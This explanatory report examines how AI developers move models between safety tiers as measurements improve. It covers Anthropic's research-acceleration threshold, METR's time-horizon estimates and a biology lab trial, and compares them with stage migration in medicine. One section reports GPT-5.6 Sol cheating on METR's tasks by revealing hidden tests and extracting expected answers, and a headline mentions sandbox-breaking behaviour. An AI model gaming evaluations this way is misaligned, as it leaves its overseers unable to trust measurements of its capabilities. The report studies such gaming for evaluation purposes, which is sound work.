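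METR had already criticised this kind of evidence in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). METR objected to the size of the survey, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options, and noted that it had found in its own research how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the important possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it.

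In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold either, because the model was about as good at AI research as Claude Mythos 5 and not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. Like the comparison of gpt-oss with o3, this comparison avoids the problem of an easy test but depends on an earlier judgement. A developer that relies on several such comparisons in a row should therefore occasionally retest the first model.

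A positive result on an easy test can also be hard to interpret. In September Anthropic tested how well a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 that almost never refuses requests could run an influence campaign. The model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation, which is separate from the four thresholds in its scaling policy. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to be too easy for current models and because its targets were simulated people.

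Anthropic had good reason to doubt the result, but the same test can't rule out that the model reached the threshold. In February, OpenAI had treated a model as High when it couldn't rule out that level of capability. Companies don't always choose the more cautious option when the evidence is unclear, and their choice depends largely on whether they describe the uncertainty as a failure to rule out a danger or a failure to show one.

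Anthropic did act on uncertainty in another assessment. In July it rated the risk from misaligned models as "very low", and in its August risk report it raised the rating to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating to reflect uncertainty, not new evidence. The reasoning was the same as in a precautionary designation, although the change was to a risk rating and not a safety tier.

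Two companies can reach different conclusions from similar cybersecurity scores. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November together with Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. In an internal test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities without being told where they were, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, adds that the model scored near the maximum on ExploitBench, where Astra scored 100%.

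Anthropic nevertheless placed Mythos 5.2 below a separate "Tier 2" for cyberattacks, which requires a model to conduct operations entirely on its own, develop new methods of attack, and adapt to stay inside a system. These tasks are harder than finding and exploiting flaws, so the two companies may both be right, but scores on a saturated benchmark can't show whether they are. thezvi asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind.

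In biology, thezvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 doesn't cross the threshold for novel weapons. In one exercise, expert teams worked with the model on a task involving phages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's proposal has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still exaggerated how new its ideas were. The numbers are rising, and Anthropic hasn't published how high they must be for it to change the tier.

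### Anthropic's research threshold and the pace of progress

Zinner explains that, under Anthropic's threshold for automated research, the pace of progress counts as doubled only if Anthropic makes two years' worth of progress in one year. That year is compared with both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring even faster progress if it continues.

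Anthropic's position changed across successive versions of the prospectus for its share offering in the autumn of 2026. In the first version, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that it also warned that AI-assisted research might make its models more capable faster than it could develop suitable safety measures. On 2 November it acknowledged that it had already missed one such acceleration, and added that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, and deleted a sentence stating that none of its current models exceeded it. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

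METR published an independent estimate between the second and third versions, on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and had access to training data, computing figures, staff interviews and results from unreleased models. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

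Taking other evidence into account as well, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty, which would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. But under Anthropic's definition, the figure to compare with 2 is the total acceleration, and automation only has to explain a substantial part of it.

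Other estimates from the same months vary, partly because they cover different models and use different data:

| Estimate | Acceleration | Uncertainty or basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August risk report | Less than 2 | Leading indicators up to mid-July |
| METR, from the figures in the unredacted August report | 1.97 | METR thought the threshold might already have been met |
| Anthropic, for Opus 5.5 in September | At least 1.5 | Lower limit only |
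| Anthropic, for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | Without the newest unreleased models |
| METR, November | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Anthropic, for Mythos 5.2 in November | 1.88 | 1.62 to 2.28 |

Part of the increase came from including more recent models. METR's figure was higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR had data on models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three internal models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that Anthropic finished training between July and October. An outsider looking only at released models would have underestimated how fast the company was moving. METR's better access made its estimate more sensitive, but the extra data also came from more capable models.

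The figure of 1.97 is a clearer example of how analysis can change a result, because only the interpretation differed. Anthropic had concluded that the acceleration was less than twofold, and METR derived 1.97 from the company's own data on the same models. According to Zinner, METR thought that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration, but most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards the view that the company had not met the threshold by mid-July.

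### Did Mythos 5.2 cross the line?

On 9 November, the day before the last of these filings, Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety) in which it did not place Mythos 5.2 over the research threshold. The card's best estimate was an acceleration of 1.88 times. To see how uncertain this was, Anthropic fitted the trend 100 times, and thezvi points out that 32 of the results were 2 or more.

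From this, thezvi concludes that Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and should have treated it as if it had. If the 100 results fairly reflect the uncertainty, there was roughly a one-in-three chance that the true figure was at least 2. That is far above the cut-off of about 5% in the previous section's example, though the cost of the safeguards and the harm they avert may differ here. In 2025, when Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold, it applied the stricter protections.

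The estimate measures the company's overall trend, so it doesn't show how much of the acceleration comes from using Mythos 5.2. The trend had also steepened earlier, by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3 when Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, according to hugobowne, and the company attributed that to advances by its human researchers. These are reasons to doubt that Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, but they don't rule it out.

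The released model may also be the wrong one to examine. Anthropic deliberately held some of the model's research abilities at about the level of Opus 5.5 during training, according to Mynavi News' *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表 性能と速度を向上、API料金は20％引き下げ* (2026). thezvi reports that METR tested an earlier version that was better at AI research than the released one, and suspects that Anthropic weakened the model to keep it under the threshold. A less suspicious explanation is that Anthropic did not want to sell rivals a tool for speeding up their own research. In either case, the pace of research inside Anthropic depends on the models its own staff use, which may be stronger than those it sells.

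After testing that earlier version, METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate Anthropic's AI research. But Anthropic told METR that the model solved a clear majority of the tasks in an internal benchmark, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. A model can therefore be well short of one of the policy's two conditions, replacing the whole research staff, while the company is very close to the other, doubling the pace.

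### Faster researchers and faster progress

Employees' own estimates are much higher than METR's. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as normal, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because respondents had given them little thought and because they described individual productivity, not the whole company's.

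Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the effect from the amount of code instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Coding is only part of research, so a researcher's total output must have risen by less. But if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model that Kwa tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled that output. The assumption about quality is strong, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

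Even if Kwa is right, this wouldn't meet the threshold, because researchers also need computing power for experiments and have to wait for results. According to hugobowne, Anthropic thinks that a fourfold gain in productivity would not double the pace of progress. In a simple model where the pace is proportional to $u^{\alpha}$ and $u$ is researchers' productivity, Anthropic's view implies that $\alpha$ is below 0.5, because $4^{0.5}=2$. If productivity had risen twelvefold, a pace 1.9 times the old one would imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.26. The employees' polls and METR's estimate therefore don't necessarily conflict, although the polls may be wrong.

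### A determination based on a forecast

Anthropic did not have to settle the argument about current models in its 10 November determination, because its policy allows it to act on what it expects. Estimates were already at about 1.9, so it had to expect only a small increase. A rise of around 5% in the pace would bring 1.9 up to 2, and so would a baseline 5% lower than METR had assumed.

The policy allows forecasts for good reason. Benchmark trends lag behind research because a company must do the research, train a model and test it before a score appears. If Anthropic waited until the trend had clearly doubled, the stronger protections would come months late. METR's doubts about the August risk report show how such a delay can happen.

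Outsiders can't check a forecast whose basis is secret. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much faster it expects them to make its research, or when. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts, but the company removed them from METR's public report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR as saying that it wrote about 100 pages and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

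Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him explaining that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stands in relation to its policy.

METR pointed out ways its estimate could be wrong. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and may exaggerate improvement on other kinds of work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison. But if AI takes over more of the research, the estimate may soon be too low. METR found no clear sign of an obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several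 times during the investigation.

Unlike OpenAI's decision about Astra, the determination has not led to a clearly defined new set of restrictions. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications. Zinner describes the plans in Anthropic's policy for this situation. The company intends to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans more ambitious security research, systematic checks for misalignment, and internal tests of its safeguards that find more jailbreaks than all participants in its public reward programmes combined.

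Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October the company met its goal of matching or beating those outside participants for the classifiers that guard against biological weapons. It had built an automated system and compared the system's findings with those of the reward programmes that ran from April to September. For this measure, meeting the threshold a month later therefore required Anthropic to maintain and extend work it had already finished.

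### What caused each decision

None of these decisions is a pure case of reclassification by a better test, in which a developer tests an unchanged model more thoroughly and moves it into a stricter tier. The main causes were stronger models, tests that could no longer rule a threshold out, and, for Anthropic's research threshold, a forecast:

| Decision | Conclusion | Main cause | Part played by better testing |
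|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out | Stronger model, and tests that no longer gave a clear negative | Sonnet 4 took the same test and stayed below |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Precaution | Stronger model with new tools | No sign that it decided the matter |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Could not rule out | Model trained to find vulnerabilities | No sign that it decided the matter |
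| Astra, August 2026 | Could not rule out | Stronger model | Small, since early results were enough |
| Astra, September 2026 | Threshold met | Stronger model | Large, since expert-led attacks supplied the proof |
| Anthropic's research threshold, November 2026 | Threshold met | Forecast and overall trend | Newer models and METR's wider access raised the estimates |

Developers may have found such cases without publishing them. They also have little incentive to retest an old model after releasing its successor. GPT-5.6 Sol would become such a case if it succeeded in the same expert-led tests as Astra and OpenAI then moved it to Critical.

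## Can better measurement move a model to a lower tier?

If GPT-5.6 Sol took Astra's expert-led tests and failed them, that alone would not justify moving it below High, because a new low score doesn't invalidate an earlier high one. But a better measurement can show that the earlier score was too high, as happened when METR corrected its estimates of the length of tasks AI models can complete. Researchers can also observe what people do with a model instead of estimating what they could do, as in a recent laboratory trial in biology.

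### A correction that lowered METR's estimates

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it has an even chance of success, where a task's length is the time it would take a person. METR estimates it from 228 tasks, which would take a person anything from one second to more than 20 hours. Each model usually attempts each task eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

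$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon isn't how long a model can work on its own, a misreading that one of the measure's main authors corrected in a post for METR (2026).

It measures capability on one set of tasks and doesn't set a safety tier either. A developer still has to decide what the result means for a threshold written in words. Anthropic's scaling policy of May 2025 came close to using such a measure, with a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test further and prepare stronger security, but that wouldn't by itself put the model over a threshold.

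On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had made its fitted curves slightly too shallow. METR (2026) reports that the correction reduced the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, although the models and their test results had not changed. For example, if a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, the formula gives a time horizon of $2\times 4^{1/\beta}$ hours, which is 9.3 hours if the slope $\beta$ is 0.9 but 8 hours if it is 1. METR has few tasks long enough to show where the strongest models start to fail, so their estimated time horizons depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

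The same correction generally raised the 80% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds four times out of five, so recent models looked stronger by that measure even though their 50% horizons fell. An attacker who can easily retry may only need a model to succeed half the time, while a company that wants to hand its research over to a model needs more reliability.

METR also tried other reasonable calculations on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest time horizon at that point:

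| Calculation | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 12 hours |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counts as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 5.3 hours |

Oddly, the second row gives the model a better record but a shorter time horizon. This happens because a few slips on very easy tasks had flattened the whole curve. The adjustment for task lengths lowers the result because the longest tasks in noisy data are probably slightly shorter than they seem. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. METR warns that this adjustment is very uncertain, and most of the alternative results lie within confidence intervals that were already wide.

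These reductions are also small compared with the pace of progress. Time horizons rose about sixfold in the nine months to January 2026, according to METR. At that rate, about five weeks of progress would offset a 20% cut. A cut of that size might bring a model just above a threshold back below it, but the model's successor would probably cross the threshold anyway.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

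METR tried to measure Sol in June 2026 but could not get a usable number, because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. Some of Sol's submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests used to grade its work. In another task, Sol extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

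| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating as failure, which may give too low a result, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit of the interval equals more than five years of full-time work. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks last 16 hours or more.

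The choice greatly affects how Sol compares with other models. At 11.3 hours, it would be roughly level with Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of everything METR had measured. METR judged that Sol was not far beyond the other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says its conclusions did not change as a result.

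### Why a test may overstate a model's abilities

When a model exploits a scoring system, the result can be a false positive, depending on which capability the testers are measuring. Extracting a hidden answer is weak evidence that Sol can write the software in question, but stronger evidence that it can find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. A developer could reasonably discard such a run when assessing AI research capability and keep it when assessing cybersecurity capability.

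A model's score can also be too high because the model was trained on material related to the test. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that only 14 of METR's tasks lasted between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for leading models in 2025. Because the topic of each task was public, a developer could inflate its model's result by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. Four extra successes would raise the model's success rate in that range by 29 percentage points.

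Testers can look for leaks by using only tasks they have kept private, or by writing new ones, as OpenAI did for Astra. But a lower score on the private tasks doesn't prove a leak. Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40% when METR removed the 34 tasks with public solutions, while other models' results mostly moved by 5–10%. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of AI research tasks that involve optimisation, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the research tasks. METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. If so, a developer that used only the private tasks would have removed evidence of a real ability.

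A test can also be easier than the task it represents. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Troubleshooting is a real ability, but someone who wants to make a weapon also has to carry out the experiments.

### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps in a physical laboratory. This is the trial mentioned earlier in which AI had no significant effect. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. All had four hours of training in using AI before they learned their group.

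The participants then worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus, all steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

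Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6%) without it. AI may have helped with individual steps. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

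The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

### Would the trial justify a lower tier?

Claude Opus 4 was one of the models available to the participants, so the trial is directly relevant to Anthropic's decision to give it ASL-3 protections as a precaution. The result surprised most experts and professional forecasters. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, reports that several people somewhat lowered their estimates of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's predictions.

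However, the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%.

Suppose a developer had thought there was a 20% chance that AI doubled the odds, and an 80% chance that it made no difference. Learning only that the result was not significant would reduce the 20% to about 14%. The actual counts are stronger evidence, because the AI group did slightly worse, and reduce it to just under 10%. That is still twice the 4.8% cut-off in the earlier example about the cost of errors. (It is also unclear whether a doubling would cross Anthropic's threshold, which refers to "significantly"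 helping people and gives no number.)

The trial doesn't quite match the threshold either. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic imagined an attacker with funding and up to a year to work, whereas the participants had 156 hours in the laboratory. Many in the AI group also made limited use of the models, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image. The trial therefore measured what beginners could get out of the models, and people with more practice or better tools might have got more. However, a real attempt would be harder than the trial, because the attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps into one continuous project.

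Testing beginners leaves out the people who might benefit most. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI may let sophisticated actors explore and improve dangerous designs much faster, and may help them remove safeguards from specialised biological models. A trial with undergraduates can't test this. Beginners were a sensible choice for Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, but the result doesn't carry over to its threshold for novel weapons.

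The trial also lagged behind model releases. Four new leading models came out while it was running, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, about nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4. They warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate, partly because later models and tools may be more helpful. The trial gives good reason to think mid-2025 models helped beginners less than their benchmark scores suggested. It isn't strong enough evidence to justify removing the precaution from Opus 4, and it can't justify removing it from a model released in 2026.

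### What the frameworks say about moving down

When Anthropic announced the ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 as a precaution, it said it would keep testing the model and "may remove or adjust" the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold.

To keep a model in the lower tier under the policy in force at the time, Anthropic had to identify the most important ways someone could misuse the model and produce strong evidence from tests that it lacked the necessary skills. Anthropic also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't draw those skills out, and forecast whether better training or elicitation would change the result before the next round of tests. Presumably it would have had to do the same to move Opus 4 back. The trial by Hong and colleagues would help with the evidence about skills, but not much with elicitation, because testers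 were supposed to consider better scaffolding, further training and expert prompting. If Anthropic couldn't meet these requirements, the precaution applied, and Anthropic wrote in the policy that this might last for "a substantial period".

None of the company documents, reviews or news reports discussed so far describes a developer moving a model to a lower tier after a better measurement. A developer may have done so without announcing it. But a developer gains little from lowering a model's tier once the safeguards exist and newer models need them too.

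Anthropic has relaxed what a tier requires, which can have a similar effect. In the month it released Opus 4, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who have or can request access to the systems that process a model's weights. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic's reason was that models at this level did not warrant protection against sophisticated insiders. The 2025 policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act.

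Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. They argue that outsiders can't easily distinguish a reasonable adjustment from a lower standard unless companies publish each change with the reason for it. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes and the reasons for them, which is how outsiders could see the change to ASL-3.

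### Should lowering a tier require stronger evidence?

The cost-of-error rule already makes it harder to lower a tier than to raise one. With the 4.8% cut-off from the earlier example, a small chance of danger is enough to move a model up, but to move it down, a developer must be more than 95% confident that it is below the threshold. The disagreement is about whether to require more than this.

In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, someone who wrote tasks for METR's tests sympathises with the idea that people who claim AI is safe need airtight proof, while their opponents need only show reasonable doubt. Taken literally, this would make every move to a stricter tier permanent, because no number of failed tests can prove that a model lacks an ability.

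A better argument is that a developer usually benefits from a lower tier and can often choose between several defensible analyses. METR's calculations for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5.3 to 12 hours, so a company that wanted a low number could have more than halved the standard estimate without doing anything obviously wrong. It could also repeat a test until the model fails. If a test detects a dangerous model 90% of the time, five independent attempts have a 41% chance of producing at least one negative result ($1-0.9^5$).

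Putting a model in too strict a tier is also easier to undo than putting it in too low a tier. A company can remove unnecessary safeguards later, but if it weakens its security and someone steals the model's weights, it can't get them back. This argument is weaker for safeguards against misuse of a model that runs only on the company's own servers, because the company can tighten them again, although someone may have misused the model in the meantime.

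One argument against a higher bar is that false positives accumulate with repeated testing. If a test wrongly flags 20% of harmless models, a harmless model has a 67% chance of at least one positive in five independent attempts ($1-0.8^5$). If any positive moves a model up and almost nothing moves it down, most models will eventually be in the stricter tier, and people will no longer be able to use the tier to identify the dangerous ones.

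Unneeded safeguards also burden users. Anthropic acknowledges that its ASL-3 protections may sometimes affect legitimate questions, and the trial's co-author writing for METR expects refusals of scientific questions to matter more as models become more useful to science. Developers may also be less willing to place a model in a stricter tier as a precaution, or to run a sensitive test at all, if they know they can never reverse the outcome.

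Both calculations go wrong because someone acts on the most convenient result, whether reassuring or alarming. A developer can avoid this by deciding in advance which tests and analysis will count, and using all the results together. With that safeguard, the cost-of-error rule seems demanding enough for measures that a developer can quickly restore, but an extra margin makes more sense for protection against theft.

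How much a developer has to explain also depends on why the model moved up. If the move was a precaution, as with Opus 4, better evidence that the model is below the threshold would be enough. For Astra, OpenAI would have to show that the complete attacks its experts recorded were not genuine, and a low score on a later test wouldn't show that.

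## What happened in medicine and food regulation when tests became more sensitive?

AI developers have published no clear case in which a better test alone moved an unchanged model into a stricter tier, but doctors and food regulators have dealt with similar reclassifications for decades. Better scans have led doctors to assign cancer patients to later stages, a better blood test has given people a heart diagnosis that an older test would have missed, and better chemical analysis has found residues in food previously classified as clean. Each time, people had to decide whether the new category called for a different response.

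### How better scans can raise survival in every stage

Doctors assign each cancer a stage based on how far it has spread, and use the stage to choose a treatment and predict survival. Suppose an old scan puts 60 of a hospital's 100 cancer patients in the early stage and 40 in the late stage. A new scan then finds small, distant tumours in 20 of the early-stage patients, so doctors move those 20 to the late stage. Nobody's treatment changes, and 8 of the 20 survive for five years, as they would have without the new scan.

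| | Early-stage survivors | Late-stage survivors | All survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scan | 42 of 60 (70%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 50 of 100 |
| New scan | 34 of 40 (85%) | 16 of 60 (27%) | 50 of 100 |

The survival rate has risen in both stages, but the same 50 people survive. The patients who moved had a survival rate of 40%, which was lower than the early-stage average and higher than the late-stage average, so moving them raised both averages.

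Feinstein, Sosin and Wells named this the Will Rogers phenomenon in 1985, after a joke attributed to the American comedian that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. Doctors also call it stage migration. According to *The Will Rogers phenomenon, breast cancer and race*, the three researchers compared lung cancer patients from 1977 with an earlier group and thought the improvement within stages was a statistical artefact.

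The simplest remedy is to look at all patients together, because stage migration doesn't affect overall survival (*Using relative survival measures for cross-sectional and longitudinal benchmarks*). *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* (2026) applies this to a quality standard for how thoroughly hospitals examine lymph nodes in lung cancer surgery. A more thorough examination will improve survival figures both for patients with cancer in their nodes and for those without, even if it helps nobody. Registry studies that group patients by stage therefore can't show that the standard works. Large recent studies of overall survival in early-stage disease have found no benefit, although they may be biased towards finding none.

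Real improvements in survival can occur alongside stage migration. *Improved survival time trends in Hodgkin's lymphoma* found that stage I diagnoses in American data fell by 21% between 1983 and 2011, while stage II diagnoses rose by about the same amount. More sensitive scans may have caused some of this shift, but overall survival also improved. *Will Rogers revisited*, a study of 3,592 patients with colorectal cancer, found that survival was better when pathologists had examined more lymph nodes. This was true both within stages and across the whole population, so stage migration can't be the full explanation. Hospitals that examined more nodes may also have given better care.

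It also helps to record the exact measurement along with the category. *Impact of tumour size on axillary involvement and distant dissemination* compared breast cancer patients from two periods. When the researchers adjusted only for whether a tumour was above or below 3 cm, patients from one period seemed to have a 29% higher risk of the cancer spreading within five years. When they adjusted for the actual size, the difference shrank to 9% and could have been due to chance.

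The same thing could happen with safety tiers. Suppose eight models in a lower tier cause an average of 2 incidents a year each, and two models in a stricter tier cause 10 each. A better test moves a model with 5 incidents a year into the stricter tier. The average falls from 2 to about 1.6 in the lower tier and from 10 to about 8.3 in the stricter one, so both tiers look safer, although the total is still 36 incidents a year. To judge whether a new tier system works, researchers can avoid this error by counting incidents across all models, or by using the same test to sort the models from before and after the change. Developers can make such sorting possible by publishing scores as well as tiers.

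### A more sensitive test for heart attacks

A large trial in Scotland did sort all its patients with the same test. *High-sensitivity troponin in the evaluation of patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome* (Shah, Anand and colleagues, 2018) studied a new blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The trial enrolled 48,282 consecutive patients with a suspected heart attack or similar emergency at ten hospitals.

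Every hospital began with its existing test. After at least six months, five hospitals chosen at random switched to the new one, and the other five switched about six months later. The researchers ran both tests on patients' blood throughout, but doctors saw only the results of the test their hospital was using. The researchers could therefore identify patients the new test would have reclassified, even while its results were hidden, and compare them with similar patients whose doctors could act on the results. Because the same test defined both groups, stage migration couldn't distort the comparison.

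The new test lowered the threshold from 40 or 50 nanograms per litre, depending on the hospital, to 34 for men and 16 for women. The new thresholds were based on the 99th percentile of a healthy population, the level that only 1% of healthy people exceed. Because the trial examined a more precise instrument and lower thresholds together, it can't separate their effects.

Of the 10,360 patients with raised troponin, 1,771 (17%) were above the threshold only on the new test. Most of these reclassified patients (83%) were women, for whom the threshold had fallen furthest. When doctors could see the new results, the share of reclassified patients who had an X-ray examination of their coronary arteries rose from 4% to 11%, and the share given a new drug to prevent blood clots rose from 9% to 18%. Their median hospital stay rose from 21 hours to 51.

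Shah and colleagues found no clear benefit for these patients after a year. By then, 15% of the reclassified patients had had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease when doctors could not see the new test's results, compared with 12% when they could. After adjustment for differences between hospitals, patients and dates, the odds of either outcome were 1.10 times as high when doctors could see the results, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.61. The trial could therefore have missed a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

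One explanation is that the new diagnosis often didn't lead to helpful treatment. Only a third of the reclassified patients had the classic kind of heart attack, in which a clot blocks a coronary artery, compared with 60% of those the old test had identified. About half had damage to the heart muscle without signs of a restricted blood supply, and no randomised trial had shown how to treat them. Many were already taking preventive drugs, and only about one in ten received an additional drug or examination because of the new test.

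Within a year, 13% of the reclassified patients had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease, compared with about 2% of patients whose troponin was normal. The test had found people at real risk, so they were not simply overdiagnosed. Overdiagnosis means finding a real abnormality that would never have harmed the patient, whereas in a false positive the abnormality isn't there. The difficulty was knowing what to do for these patients.

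An earlier reduction in the threshold, from 200 to 50 nanograms per litre, had been more successful. Some of the same researchers had found fewer heart attacks and deaths among the patients it reclassified. The later reduction added a more varied group of patients, and the care that had helped the first group was less suited to them.

The clearest immediate benefit was to people with normal results, whose median stay fell from 7 hours to 4, perhaps because doctors were more confident in sending them home. *The Evolution of Accelerated Diagnostic Protocols for Suspected Myocardial Infarction* (2026) reports that, in a study of 4,870 patients, a very low reading on the new test together with a reassuring electrocardiogram ruled out a heart attack with 99.6% accuracy. A more sensitive capability evaluation could similarly let a developer clear a model that it would otherwise have to restrict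 as a precaution.

### What changed after five years

The results looked better after five years. In *Implementation of a high sensitivity cardiac troponin I assay*, Lee, Doudesis and colleagues (2023) followed the same patients and counted heart attacks and deaths from any cause. Among reclassified patients, 53.9% of those whose doctors saw the new results had one of these outcomes, compared with 63.0% of those whose new results were hidden. After adjustment, the risk at any given time was 18% lower when doctors saw the results (95% confidence interval 6% to 28%).

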